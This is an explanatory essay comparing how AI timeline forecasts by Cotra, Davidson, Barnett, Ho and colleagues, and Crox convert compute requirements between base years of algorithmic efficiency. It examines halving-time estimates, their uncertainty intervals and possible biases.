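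Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Scott Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, objects that Cotra's evidence for this shortfall was mostly not about algorithms. She estimated the shortfall at about 2.5 OOM, give or take 1 OOM. Her evidence included that a dialysis machine is less efficient than a kidney, that a solar panel is more efficient than a leaf, and how much computation a V100 graphics chip does per watt. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

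Over 20 years, a halving time of two years lowers a compute requirement by 3 orders of magnitude, and a halving time of eight months lowers it by 9. Estimates made by the same method in 2000 and 2020 should differ by that much. If they would have come out nearly equal, the method can't distinguish 2000 from 2020, let alone 2020 from 2025.

Some of Cotra's evidence did depend on the date. She compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and found it reasonable to call AlphaStar about as sophisticated as a bee and the language model GPT-3 more sophisticated than that. These are only impressions, but they are based on systems from 2019 and 2020, and nothing comparable existed in 2000. The neural-network hypotheses also take their ratio of computation to parameters from existing networks, and their data requirement from scaling laws of the time.

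Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion. If the two rules agree for a model of 10^11 parameters, the newer one requires about five times as much data at 3 × 10^14 parameters, and so five times as much training compute. The finding helped language model developers reduce their compute use, but it gave Cotra reason to expect a higher requirement, because her method fixes the model's size first and then estimates the data needed to train it. A forecaster who started from the performance of existing language models would have expected a lower requirement.

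The 2020 label is therefore meaningful for the neural-network hypotheses, but updating the evidence gives a different result from applying the conversion formula. Between 2020 and 2022, the formula lowers these requirements by a factor of 1.6 to 2 at Cotra's rates and by a factor of 8 at the eight-month rate, whereas redoing this one step of her calculation with the 2022 scaling law raises them about fivefold. The label means least for the evolution hypothesis, which rests mostly on a count of animals and their neurons.

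The objection matters little for conversions at Cotra's own rates, because dividing by 3 or 6 is a small change compared with an uncertainty of 1 OOM in either direction. It matters much more at the faster rate, where dividing by 181 removes 2.3 OOM, nearly all of the 2.5 OOM by which she thought artificial systems fell short of the brain. Unless the gain came from somewhere else, such as needing less training data, the conversion implies that algorithms had almost matched the brain by 2025.

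## Davidson's takeoff model, 2023: the same requirement under two base years

Davidson used Cotra's framework to study how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Epoch AI programmed his Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the growth of AI research, computing and the wider economy, and put it online. Davidson's report states the compute requirement for AGI with 2020 algorithms, but the website gives the same number with 2022 algorithms.

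### How the model dates AGI

In the model, AGI arrives when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches a fixed amount. Effective compute is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. In his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson calls the resulting eFLOP a "2020-FLOP".

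Davidson's central requirement is 10^36 eFLOP. He started from Cotra's overall median for transformative AI, 10^35 FLOP, and added one order of magnitude because AGI is plausibly harder to train. He put the threshold for performing 20% of tasks at 10^32 eFLOP, though he thought the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude.

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. On Davidson's reading of Cotra, each quantity at first grew by about 28% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Together they grew by 84% a year, or 0.36 OOM, so closing a gap of 4 OOM would take 11 years. If software doubled every eight months instead and nothing else changed, the total would be 0.69 OOM a year and closing the gap would take about six years.

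### 2020 algorithms or 2022 algorithms

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives his median requirement as about 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and he defines the model's 10^36 effective FLOP in the same way. But the website's results page puts the median at about 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which announced the website, also refers to an amount of "2022 FLOP".

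Both figures must come from the same simulation, because the dates on the results page match those in Davidson's summary to a tenth of a year. Both sources give a 10% chance of full automation by 2029.6 and a median of 2043.3.

Davidson does not explain the change of year in his summary or where he defines the unit, and neither Epoch AI's announcement nor the overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains it. The most likely reason is that the simulation starts in 2022. Davidson gives 2022 values for the number of researchers and for spending on hardware research, and the simplest way to run the model is to set software to 1 in the first year. A requirement of 10^36 would then be in 2022 terms, whatever year its author had in mind.

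Davidson's wording also suggests that he did not distinguish sharply between the two years. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he describes the requirement "using 2020 algorithms" as the requirement given today's ideas. The post weights tasks by their economic value in 2022, while the summary uses their value in 2020. In the summary, he imagines scaling up the largest existing training run (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) by a factor of 300 and calls the result 10^27 effective FLOP. This leaves out two years of software progress, but the rate he assumes is slow enough that the omission nearly disappears in rounding.

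Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms should have fallen to 5.7 × 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms if the compute needed halves every 2.5 years (a factor of 1.7), or to 1.25 × 10^35 FLOP if it halves every eight months (a factor of 8). If the model did start from 10^36 FLOP in 2022, it set the requirement for AGI slightly too high.

When Davidson raised the requirement from 10^33 to 10^36 FLOP, full automation moved from 2038 to 2044, and raising it again to 10^39 moved it to 2050. That is roughly two years per order of magnitude, though he also widened the gap between the thresholds at the same time. At the slow rate, the missing conversion therefore delays AGI by about six months. At the eight-month rate, the delay would be up to two years, and probably less, because faster software progress also shortens the time each order of magnitude takes. Even two years is small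 compared with the uncertainty in Davidson's simulations, which put a 20% chance on full automation before late 2032 and a 20% chance on its coming after 2070.

### Three speeds for software in one report

A reader who wants to convert Davidson's requirement to 2025 can find at least three different rates in his summary:

| How Davidson uses the rate | Doubling time of software | 2020→2022 | 2020→2025 | 10^36 FLOP (2020) restated for 2025 |
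|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about training AGI | 2.5 years | 1.7× | 4× | 2.5 × 10^35 |
| Illustration: one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten in 2020 | 18 months | 2.5× | 10× | 10^35 |
| Description of current AI software | About 1 year | 4× | 32× | 3.1 × 10^34 |

Only the 2.5-year rate is an input to the forecast. Davidson probably chose the tenfold gain in his illustration because ten is a round number. The yearly doubling comes from his discussion of what happens after AGI, where he writes that software is "already doubling roughly once per year".

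The one-year and 2.5-year doubling times partly describe different things. Davidson believed that algorithms for particular tasks were doubling in efficiency every one to two years and that algorithms for training AGI would improve more slowly. However, he used the one-year doubling time to estimate how fast AGI systems would improve their own software. He expected them to increase research effort more than tenfold, which would cut the doubling time from a year to about a month. The same tenfold increase would cut a 2.5-year doubling time to three months. His conclusion that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year might still hold at the slower rate, since it depends mostly on research speeding up. A conversion between base years is more sensitive to the choice, because using a one-year doubling time instead of 2.5 years raises the five-year factor from 4 to 32.

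The full report implies a still faster rate. Davidson assumed that the language model GPT-3 had about 100 times as much physical compute as GPT-2 and algorithms about three times as efficient. OpenAI presented the two models about 15 months apart, so his assumption implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine or ten months, or grew by a factor of about 80 over five years. The assumption was a rough guess about one pair of models, but the rate it implies is much closer to Ho and colleagues' later eight-month estimate than to the rate in his forecast.

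### Why he chose the slowest rate

Davidson started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and, following Cotra's reasoning, assumed roughly half that rate of progress. He added that progress towards AGI might resemble the average across all areas of AI, and that progress is probably faster in the areas where people measure it.

He also knew of evidence for a faster rate. Some new algorithms seemed to save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the requirement for AGI could be falling faster than the one for ImageNet. People he had spoken to also thought language models were improving faster than image classifiers. He called the 2.5-year assumption conservative and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

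The effect of two to five years is modest given how much the assumption changes the 2020-to-2025 conversion factor. One reason is that software is only one of the three quantities that raise effective compute. Another is that, in the model, AI speeds up research well before AGI, so progress is fast in the last years even if it started slowly.

### A rate that depends on research spending

The 2.5-year doubling time is only a starting point in the model. Cotra extrapolated a trend in time, whereas Davidson made software depend on how much people spend on research. He used a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics for research in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. Its central rule is that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces r doublings of software. The conversion factor is therefore

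conversion factor = (cumulative spending up to year B ÷ cumulative spending up to year A)^r

and the number of years between A and B doesn't appear in it. Time matters only because spending accumulates.

To estimate r, Davidson divided the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research inputs. A 16-month halving time corresponds to continuous software growth of 52% a year. For inputs, he used data from Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation on the number of researchers publishing papers, adjusted for salaries. The data suggested that inputs to computer vision grew 20% a year from 2012 to 2020. Dividing 52 by 20 gives about 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25 to allow for slower progress on AGI.

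Both numbers in this division are uncertain. In Besiroglu's data, inputs grew faster in other fields, at 36% a year for language processing and 42% for research on graphs. Davidson suspected that true growth was lower, partly because the data count authors rather than full-time researchers. Errors in these numbers matter more if spending speeds up or slows down. If spending keeps growing as before, the model reproduces the past trend whatever the true growth of inputs was.

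The table shows the conversion factor for five years at several growth rates of cumulative spending. Davidson expected 25% a year once governments and companies recognised AI's economic potential, and would have been surprised by growth below 15% or above 40%.

| Growth of cumulative spending | Five-year factor, r = 1.25 | Five-year factor, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 2.6× | 6.5× |
| 20% a year | 3.5× | 12× |
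| 25% a year | 4.8× | 23× |
| 40% a year | 12× | 148× |

With Davidson's r of 1.25, the highest spending growth he thought plausible gives a five-year factor of 12, close to the 13.5 from Hernandez and Brown's rate. With his initial r of 2.5, the same spending growth gives a factor near the 181 from the eight-month halving time. His simulations varied r from 0.8 to 5. At 20% spending growth, that range alone gives factors from 2.2 to 148, so his uncertainty about r covers most of the disagreement between the slow and fast halving times.

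A constant halving time also requires research spending to keep growing exponentially. Suppose annual spending has long grown at 20% a year and then stays flat. When growth stops, the cumulative total equals about five years of current spending, so it takes five more years to double, and software improves by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4, in that time. The next doubling of the total takes ten years. Progress slows, and a conversion factor based on the earlier trend would be too large. If spending surges, the factor would be too small, but only after a lag, because higher annual spending adds gradually to the cumulative total. The 2025 update of the model, *Takeoff speeds update*, assumes that training in 2024 took about ten times less compute than in 2022, whereas Davidson's original rate gives 1.7 times less.

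AI's own contribution to research makes the rate vary even more. Davidson assumed that AI would take over research tasks one by one as training runs grew. In a simplified version of his model, once AI performs about a quarter of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of software research than new human researchers do. In the full simulations, the median doubling time of software falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and 0.2 years with one year left. A doubling time of 0.2 years is fast enough to lower a compute requirement 32-fold in 12 months, so a date such as "2035 algorithms" would need to include the month.

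Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating even without new hardware if r is above 1. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative research so far. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but better software now lets the same chips run 2^r times as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, their number has more than doubled, so the next doubling takes less than a year. Davidson put the chance of such a period of acceleration at about 65%, and expected r to fall eventually. His central value of 1.25 is only just above the threshold, so his decision to halve the measured 2.5 matters more here than it does for his AGI date. Using 2.5 in the model would bring AGI forward by only about three years.

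### Barnett's estimate with 2022 algorithms

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed an alternative to Cotra's biological comparisons in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023). He estimated that training transformative AI would take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP using 2022 algorithms, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40.

Barnett's method starts from the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which uses a language model's size and amount of training data to predict how well it imitates text. As compute increases, the model's text becomes harder to tell from human text, so a judge needs to read more of it to be sure of the difference. Barnett's idea was that if a trained judge can't tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be able to do the reasoning that such a paper requires. The scaling law then gives the compute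 needed to reach that point. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), the paper behind the method, presents the result as an upper bound, because a model might do science well without writing exactly as people do.

The estimate depends heavily on how much worse human judges are than an ideal one. Barnett suggested looking at Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and asking how long a text it could write while reasoning coherently. Someone who thinks it could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post would conclude that people need at least 10 times as much text as an ideal judge, but not 50 times as much. This judgment is subjective, and Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

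The base year, however, is more meaningful here than for a neuron count, because both the scaling law and the model used to calibrate it date from 2022. Restated for 2020, the range is 1.7 × 10^30 to 1.7 × 10^35 FLOP with a halving time of 2.5 years, or 8 × 10^30 to 8 × 10^35 FLOP with a halving time of eight months. Even the larger correction shifts this five-order-of-magnitude range by less than one order of magnitude.

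The conversion does not remove Barnett's disagreement with Cotra either. The logarithmic midpoint of his range is about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, 2.5 OOM below her overall median of 10^35. Restating his midpoint for 2020 reduces the difference to 2.3 OOM at the slow rate and 1.6 OOM at the fast one. Most of the difference therefore comes from their methods. Comparing Barnett's estimate with Davidson's 10^36 would add another OOM unrelated to algorithms, because Davidson's figure is for AGI and Barnett's is for transformative AI.

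A commenter on Barnett's post entered both ends of the range into Davidson's model. The dates ran from 2029 to 2044 with r at 1.25, and from 2027 to 2033 with r at 2.5. The later date moved by 11 years, whereas Davidson gave three years for the same change. However, the commenter was adapting the website's preset scenarios, so other inputs may have differed. The correct inputs also depend on the model's base year, which is unexplained. If the model takes 2022 algorithms, as its website indicates, the commenter was right to enter Barnett's numbers unchanged. If it takes 2020 algorithms, those numbers should have been 1.7 or 8 times larger.

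Barnett later moved his base year again, to 2023. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), he centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. The new midpoint is about a third of the earlier one, close to what one year of progress at the eight-month rate would produce. The distribution is so wide that the match is probably a coincidence.

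The forecasting tool that Epoch AI built on Barnett's method has a similar mismatch of one year. A note describes its compute requirement as being for 2023 algorithms, but the formula counts algorithmic progress from 2022. The tool starts from a rate of 0.4 OOM a year, taken from computer vision, so one year of progress amounts to a factor of 2.5. That is more than Davidson's rate gives for the two years between his base years.

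## The language-model estimate of 2024: a halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues estimated the eight-month halving time from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation to the models' results, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image classifiers.

The paper's March 2024 preprint gives a median halving time of 8.4 months. Before publishing it at NeurIPS later that year, the team rechecked the data and corrected errors, which lowered the median to 6.1 months. Both abstracts give a figure of about eight months.

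### The models and the measure of performance

The team collected about 400 language models from 226 papers but could use only 231, because the rest were missing a comparable score, publication date, parameter count or training set size. Of the usable models, 103 were Transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

The scores measure how well a model predicts a standard test text. Two of the three tests, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, use the same Wikipedia articles, and the third, Penn Treebank, is an older collection of English text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(probability of the token that came next). Papers usually report the perplexity, which is e^L, and lower values of both are better. A model that always divided its probability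 evenly among 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20 and a loss of about 3.0.

Perplexity suits this purpose because researchers have reported it on the same texts for many years, whereas most AI tests become too easy within a few. But the models were small by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the top of that range is 13 OOM below Cotra's overall median of 10^35 FLOP.

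### A scaling law with time added

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training set. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and training set become, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. A, B, α and β are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks as N or D grows.

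Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink over time as well:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The new constants, p and q, are the yearly rates at which better algorithms reduce the two errors when N and D stay the same. (The paper calls them α_year and β_year.)

Reducing the error without adding parameters has the same effect as adding them. A model with N parameters at date Y performs as well as one with N × e^((p/α)(Y − Y₀)) parameters would have with the algorithms of Y₀. That larger number is its effective parameters, which grow at a rate of p/α a year. Effective data grow at q/β in the same way. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is six times the product of effective parameters and effective data, and the two growth rates add:

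halving time in years = 0.693 / (p/α + q/β)

In the preprint's main fit, p is 0.004, α is 0.068, q is 0.036 and β is 0.040. Effective parameters therefore grow at 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of fits to 100 resampled versions of the data.

The result is very sensitive to the exponents. With β at 0.04, doubling the training data reduces the data error by less than 3%, so even a small yearly improvement counts as a large saving of data. If β were 0.08, the same improvement would give a halving time of 16 months.

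Taken literally, these numbers mean that nearly all the progress came from more efficient use of data. This would matter for Cotra's neural-network hypotheses, because she fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so only the data requirement could fall. But the fit can't reliably separate gains in data efficiency from gains in parameter efficiency, although their combined rate was more stable. Neither p nor q individually differs significantly from zero, and resampling that raises one tends to lower the other. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could attribute most of the gains to parameters instead.

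### How the team chose an equation

The equation above is one of many that could describe the data. For example, each test text could have its own constants or its own rate of progress, and Transformers could have different exponents from other networks. The team tried 15 such structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, for 90 combinations.

The researchers compared versions of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each version to all the language models except one, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. An equation that merely fits quirks of the data does badly on this test. The preferred version sets E to zero and gives each of the three test texts its own A and B, but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Its mean squared error in the preprint was 0.0486, compared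 with about 0.063 for versions with no algorithmic progress.

Another version, which estimated a separate rate of progress for each text, had a marginally lower error of 0.0485. The team chose the simpler version because it predicted almost as well and gave a single rate that was easier to interpret. That choice was reasonable given the preprint's results, but after the data corrections, Ho and colleagues report errors of about 0.048 for the preferred version and 0.042 for the one with separate rates. The case for a single halving time is therefore weaker in the published paper, even within language modelling.

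They also tested a simpler equation that uses only total compute, ignoring how developers divide it between parameters and data, and got halving times of one to five months. They rejected it partly because it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens of training data as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens. Versions in which algorithms change only the exponents did little better than versions with no progress, so the team concluded that such changes had contributed little. Experiments in 2025 on the link between scale and efficiency gains challenge that conclusion.

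### The estimates before and after the corrections

In the preprint, the preferred equation gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten combinations that did best in cross-validation gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The second interval is wider because it includes some of the uncertainty about which equation is right.

Variations on the preferred equation gave similar medians. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave 8.0 months, estimating the irreducible loss gave 8.8, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1. These checks use mostly the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence against errors in the data.

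The published version pools 13 structures instead of the ten best combinations, which can share a structure. This gives a median of 7.5 months and a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, rounded to "2 to 22 months" in the abstract. The interval is labeled 95% in one sentence of the results section, but 90% in the abstract and an appendix. The actual 95% interval is 0.9 to 24.6 months.

The definition of D, the size of the training set, matters more than the team's summary suggests. Training FLOP depend on how many tokens the model processes, including repeats, and some early models went through the same small training set hundreds of times. When the team counted every token processed, the preprint's median halving time fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. In the published version, one variant of this check couldn't distinguish progress from no progress. Ho and colleagues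 distrust these results because a model learns less from each repetition, but a compute requirement includes the FLOP used on repeated data.

The corrections also lowered the estimated saving from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing a training budget. The preprint had put it at two- to fourfold for the largest models, but the published estimate is 1.25-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A 2.5-year halving time implies a total saving of 1.7-fold between 2020 and 2022. The rule alone no longer exceeds that total, although at PaLM's scale it would account for nearly all of it.

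As a more direct check, the team looked for later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity with less compute. In the published version, the halving time is 11.7 months for matching Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for matching ALiBi. Both are longer than the medians from the fitted equations, and they imply conversion factors of about 35 and 12 over five years. The team did not rely on this method because it uses few models and its results depend heavily on the choice of earlier model.

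### The range of the 2020 to 2025 conversion factor

The table puts the 95% intervals into the conversion formula for the five years from 2020 to 2025.

| Estimate | Slow end | Median | Fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 14.3 months: 18× (1.3 OOM) | 8.4 months: 140× (2.1 OOM) | 4.5 months: 10,000× (4.0 OOM) |
| Preprint, ten best combinations | 17.6 months: 11× (1.0 OOM) | 7.8 months: 210× (2.3 OOM) | 1.5 months: 10^12× (12 OOM) |
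| Published, preferred equation | 14.8 months: 17× (1.2 OOM) | 6.1 months: 910× (3.0 OOM) | 2.4 months: 3 × 10^7× (7.5 OOM) |
| Published, 13 structures | 24.6 months: 5× (0.7 OOM) | 7.5 months: 260× (2.4 OOM) | 0.9 months: 10^20× (20 OOM) |

On the preprint's first interval, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms falls to between 10^31 and 5 × 10^33 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. The usual figure of "about 2 OOM" for this reduction is the middle of a range that spans 2.7 OOM.

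The fast ends of the ranges deserve much less weight than the slow ends. Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the shortest halving times and say they report them for transparency. Even their central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, yet they never observed a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in the data, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make such a comparison possible. A halving time of 4.5 months would imply a gain of about 17 million-fold over those nine years, which is even further from anything they observed.

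Both of the preprint's intervals exclude Cotra's whole range of 24 to 42 months. The published interval for 13 structures reaches 24.6 months, so her fastest rate is just compatible with the corrected data, but Davidson's 2.5 years is not. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for image classifiers is outside both intervals for the preferred equation but well inside both pooled intervals. One could therefore cite the slow end of this evidence to defend a five-year factor of 6, but most of the estimates are faster.

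The models in the dataset end in 2023, so at least the last two of the five years are an extrapolation. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the three years to 2023 contribute a factor of about 20 and the next two a factor of 7, for a total of 140. The total would be 55 if the halving time had lengthened to 16 months after 2023, or about 1,250 if it had shortened to four. The intervals in the table don't account for such changes, because they reflect only uncertainty about the past trend, which is assumed to have continued.

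The method reveals little about changes in pace, even before 2023. The team allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. The median estimated rate was higher after the change in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a speed-up, but noted that they had too little data to detect a modest one.

Part of the average also comes from the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and is therefore already included in "2020 algorithms". Ho and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of recent large models, it was equivalent to 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Dividing the 22,000-fold gain by 9.6 leaves about 2,300-fold over nine years, a halving every 9.7 months and a five-year factor of about 74. This adjustment is appropriate only if nothing comparable happened between 2020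 and 2025. The team tried fitting the older designs alone, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

A larger doubt is whether the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of growing training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that it is, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale and the method counts that growth as new progress.

### Whether better algorithms go with larger training runs

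In the fitted equation, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe because it would mean that the leading companies and university groups of 2025 all had the same algorithms. If quality varies within a year and is related to the size of training runs, the estimated rate will be biased.

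If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most training data, their models have low losses for both reasons. The equation includes only the data and the date, so it attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to data. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress in using data, q/β, too low. If developers with better algorithms tend to use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the rate too high.

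Whitfill finds it "hard to know" from theory which way the estimate is biased and gives an argument for each direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimate too slow. But a company with much better algorithms might already lead its competitors with a modest amount of data and have no reason to pay for more, which would make the estimate too fast.

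To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for models with the same dates and training-set sizes as those in the real data. He set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between algorithmic quality and the amount of data. The fitted estimate was only 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. Over the full range of correlations, the estimate was wrong by up to about fourfold, although he warns that the size of the errors depends on how much he assumed quality varies between developers.

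Because progress compounds, a fourfold error in the rate changes the conversion factor by much more than fourfold. If the true rate were a quarter of the preprint's, the halving time would be 34 months and the five-year factor would fall from 140 to 3.4, well within the range of Cotra's assumptions. If the true rate were four times the preprint's, the factor would be about 400 million.

The only evidence Whitfill gives on the direction of the error suggests that the estimated rate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. If the experimental value is right and everything else stays the same, Ho and colleagues overstate the rate about ninefold. The halving time would be more than six years and the five-year factor only 1.7. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the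 two values could differ for many other reasons.

A rough calculation suggests that selection probably can't explain most of that ninefold difference. Whitfill's simulated results imply that training sets in the data grew about 2.6-fold a year, or by 0.95 in natural logarithms. In his simplified equation, which has only the data term, an exponent of 0.04 means that extra data lowered the logarithm of the loss by about 0.04 a year. Better algorithms lowered it by about as much again, for a total of roughly 0.07. With an exponent of 0.37, extra data alone would have lowered it by 0.35 a year, nearly five times that total. Algorithms would then have had to get worse every year to offset the difference, which is implausible.

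Ho and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. Most of their models fall between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar slopes. Another possible cause is that their preferred equation sets the irreducible loss to zero. If part of the loss can never fall, total loss responds less to extra data, and the fitted exponent will be smaller. They doubted this explanation because estimating the irreducible loss barely changed the exponents. But the estimate was almost exactly zero, so the check is weak evidence of how a realistic value would affect the exponents.

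The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence. The general objection is sound, but the bias could run in either direction. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thought progress of several times a year was likely, since other methods had produced similar rates. Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, but fixing it changed the numbers little. He proposes running experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately, or finding cases where something unrelated to algorithmic quality changed how much compute a developer used.

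### What the perplexity of a pretrained model measures

Perplexity can fall because of changes that do little for a model's abilities. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter replica of a small GPT-3 model lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. The team estimates that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change equaled almost four years of progress. Using pieces of words as tokens instead of whole words lowered an older network's perplexity by about 30%, which equaled more than three years of progress.

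Ho and colleagues argue that such changes in testing are mostly noise or happen only once, and are unlikely to produce a steady 10% a year. They also checked the effect of training on the test texts. About 85% of their models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and most of the rest had trained on both. Fitting only the first group gave a median of 5.7 months, close to the main result. These checks make it unlikely that testing practices produced the whole trend, but the practices may still have inflated it.

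Context length, the amount of text a model can consider at once, has also grown. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. The team regards longer contexts as a form of algorithmic improvement, but average perplexity may miss much of their value because it doesn't show whether a model can follow an argument through a long document.

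The equation also can't be used to separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. The distinction matters little for a compute requirement that counts both as algorithmic progress, but it matters for transformative AI if better data help only with the tasks they cover. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the benefit of better data probably appears in benchmark scores and practical use rather than in perplexity. In that case, the eight-month estimate omits a source of progress that developers spend billions of dollars a year on.

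The largest omission is post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. This includes training on examples of good answers and, more recently, training models to reason at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues excluded these methods, along with prompts that ask a model to work step by step, although they can greatly improve performance in programming and mathematics. Ho had too little public data on post-training compute to estimate its trend, but in a 2026 piece for Epoch AI his best guess for algorithmic progress including post-training was about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over five years, 10× a year would make the conversion factor 100,000, and the 80% range would give factors from 32 to about 300 million.

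## Reruns of the older forecasts with the faster rate, 2025 and 2026

After Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, forecasters could enter that rate into the older models. It affects the result in two places. For the years already past, it sets the conversion factor, and so how close existing models are to the requirement. For the years ahead, it sets how fast developers close the remaining gap. If growth is constant,

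years left = OOM still to go ÷ (OOM a year from physical compute + OOM a year from algorithms)

with the requirement and the largest training run in the same base year. A wrong conversion factor shifts the numerator by a fixed amount. A wrong future rate changes the denominator, and the resulting error in years grows with the distance still to go.

### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. He changed its assumptions about the growth of effective compute and the requirement for AGI.

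He raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5× to about 12× a year, multiplying 4× from physical compute by 3× from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives 4 to 5× a year for physical compute. That trend excludes the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent growth to 3.3× a year.

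Crox based his compute requirement for AGI on existing AI systems instead of the brain. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes about 6 OOM more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 OOM. Crox put the best existing systems at roughly 10^27 eFLOP in 2022 terms, so his requirement was 2 × 10^32 eFLOP instead of 10^36.

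| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from one run with Davidson's preferred settings. The median across his simulations was 2043.

Crox's headline date for full automation is about 2030, close to the average of his three spreadsheet scenarios. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026, the central one in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in 2035. Even the central scenario assumes algorithmic progress slows from 3× to 2.25× a year by the early 2030s. The conservative one assumes 1.5× a year throughout, so the compute needed for a given result halves about every 20 months, to allow for criticism of the language-model estimate.

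The lower requirement moves the date more than the faster growth does, and it depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. He cited a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which late-2024 models did about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given four hours. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. The range could reasonably be wider, because a test of short, self-contained problems is weak evidence of what share of a researcher's whole job AI could do.

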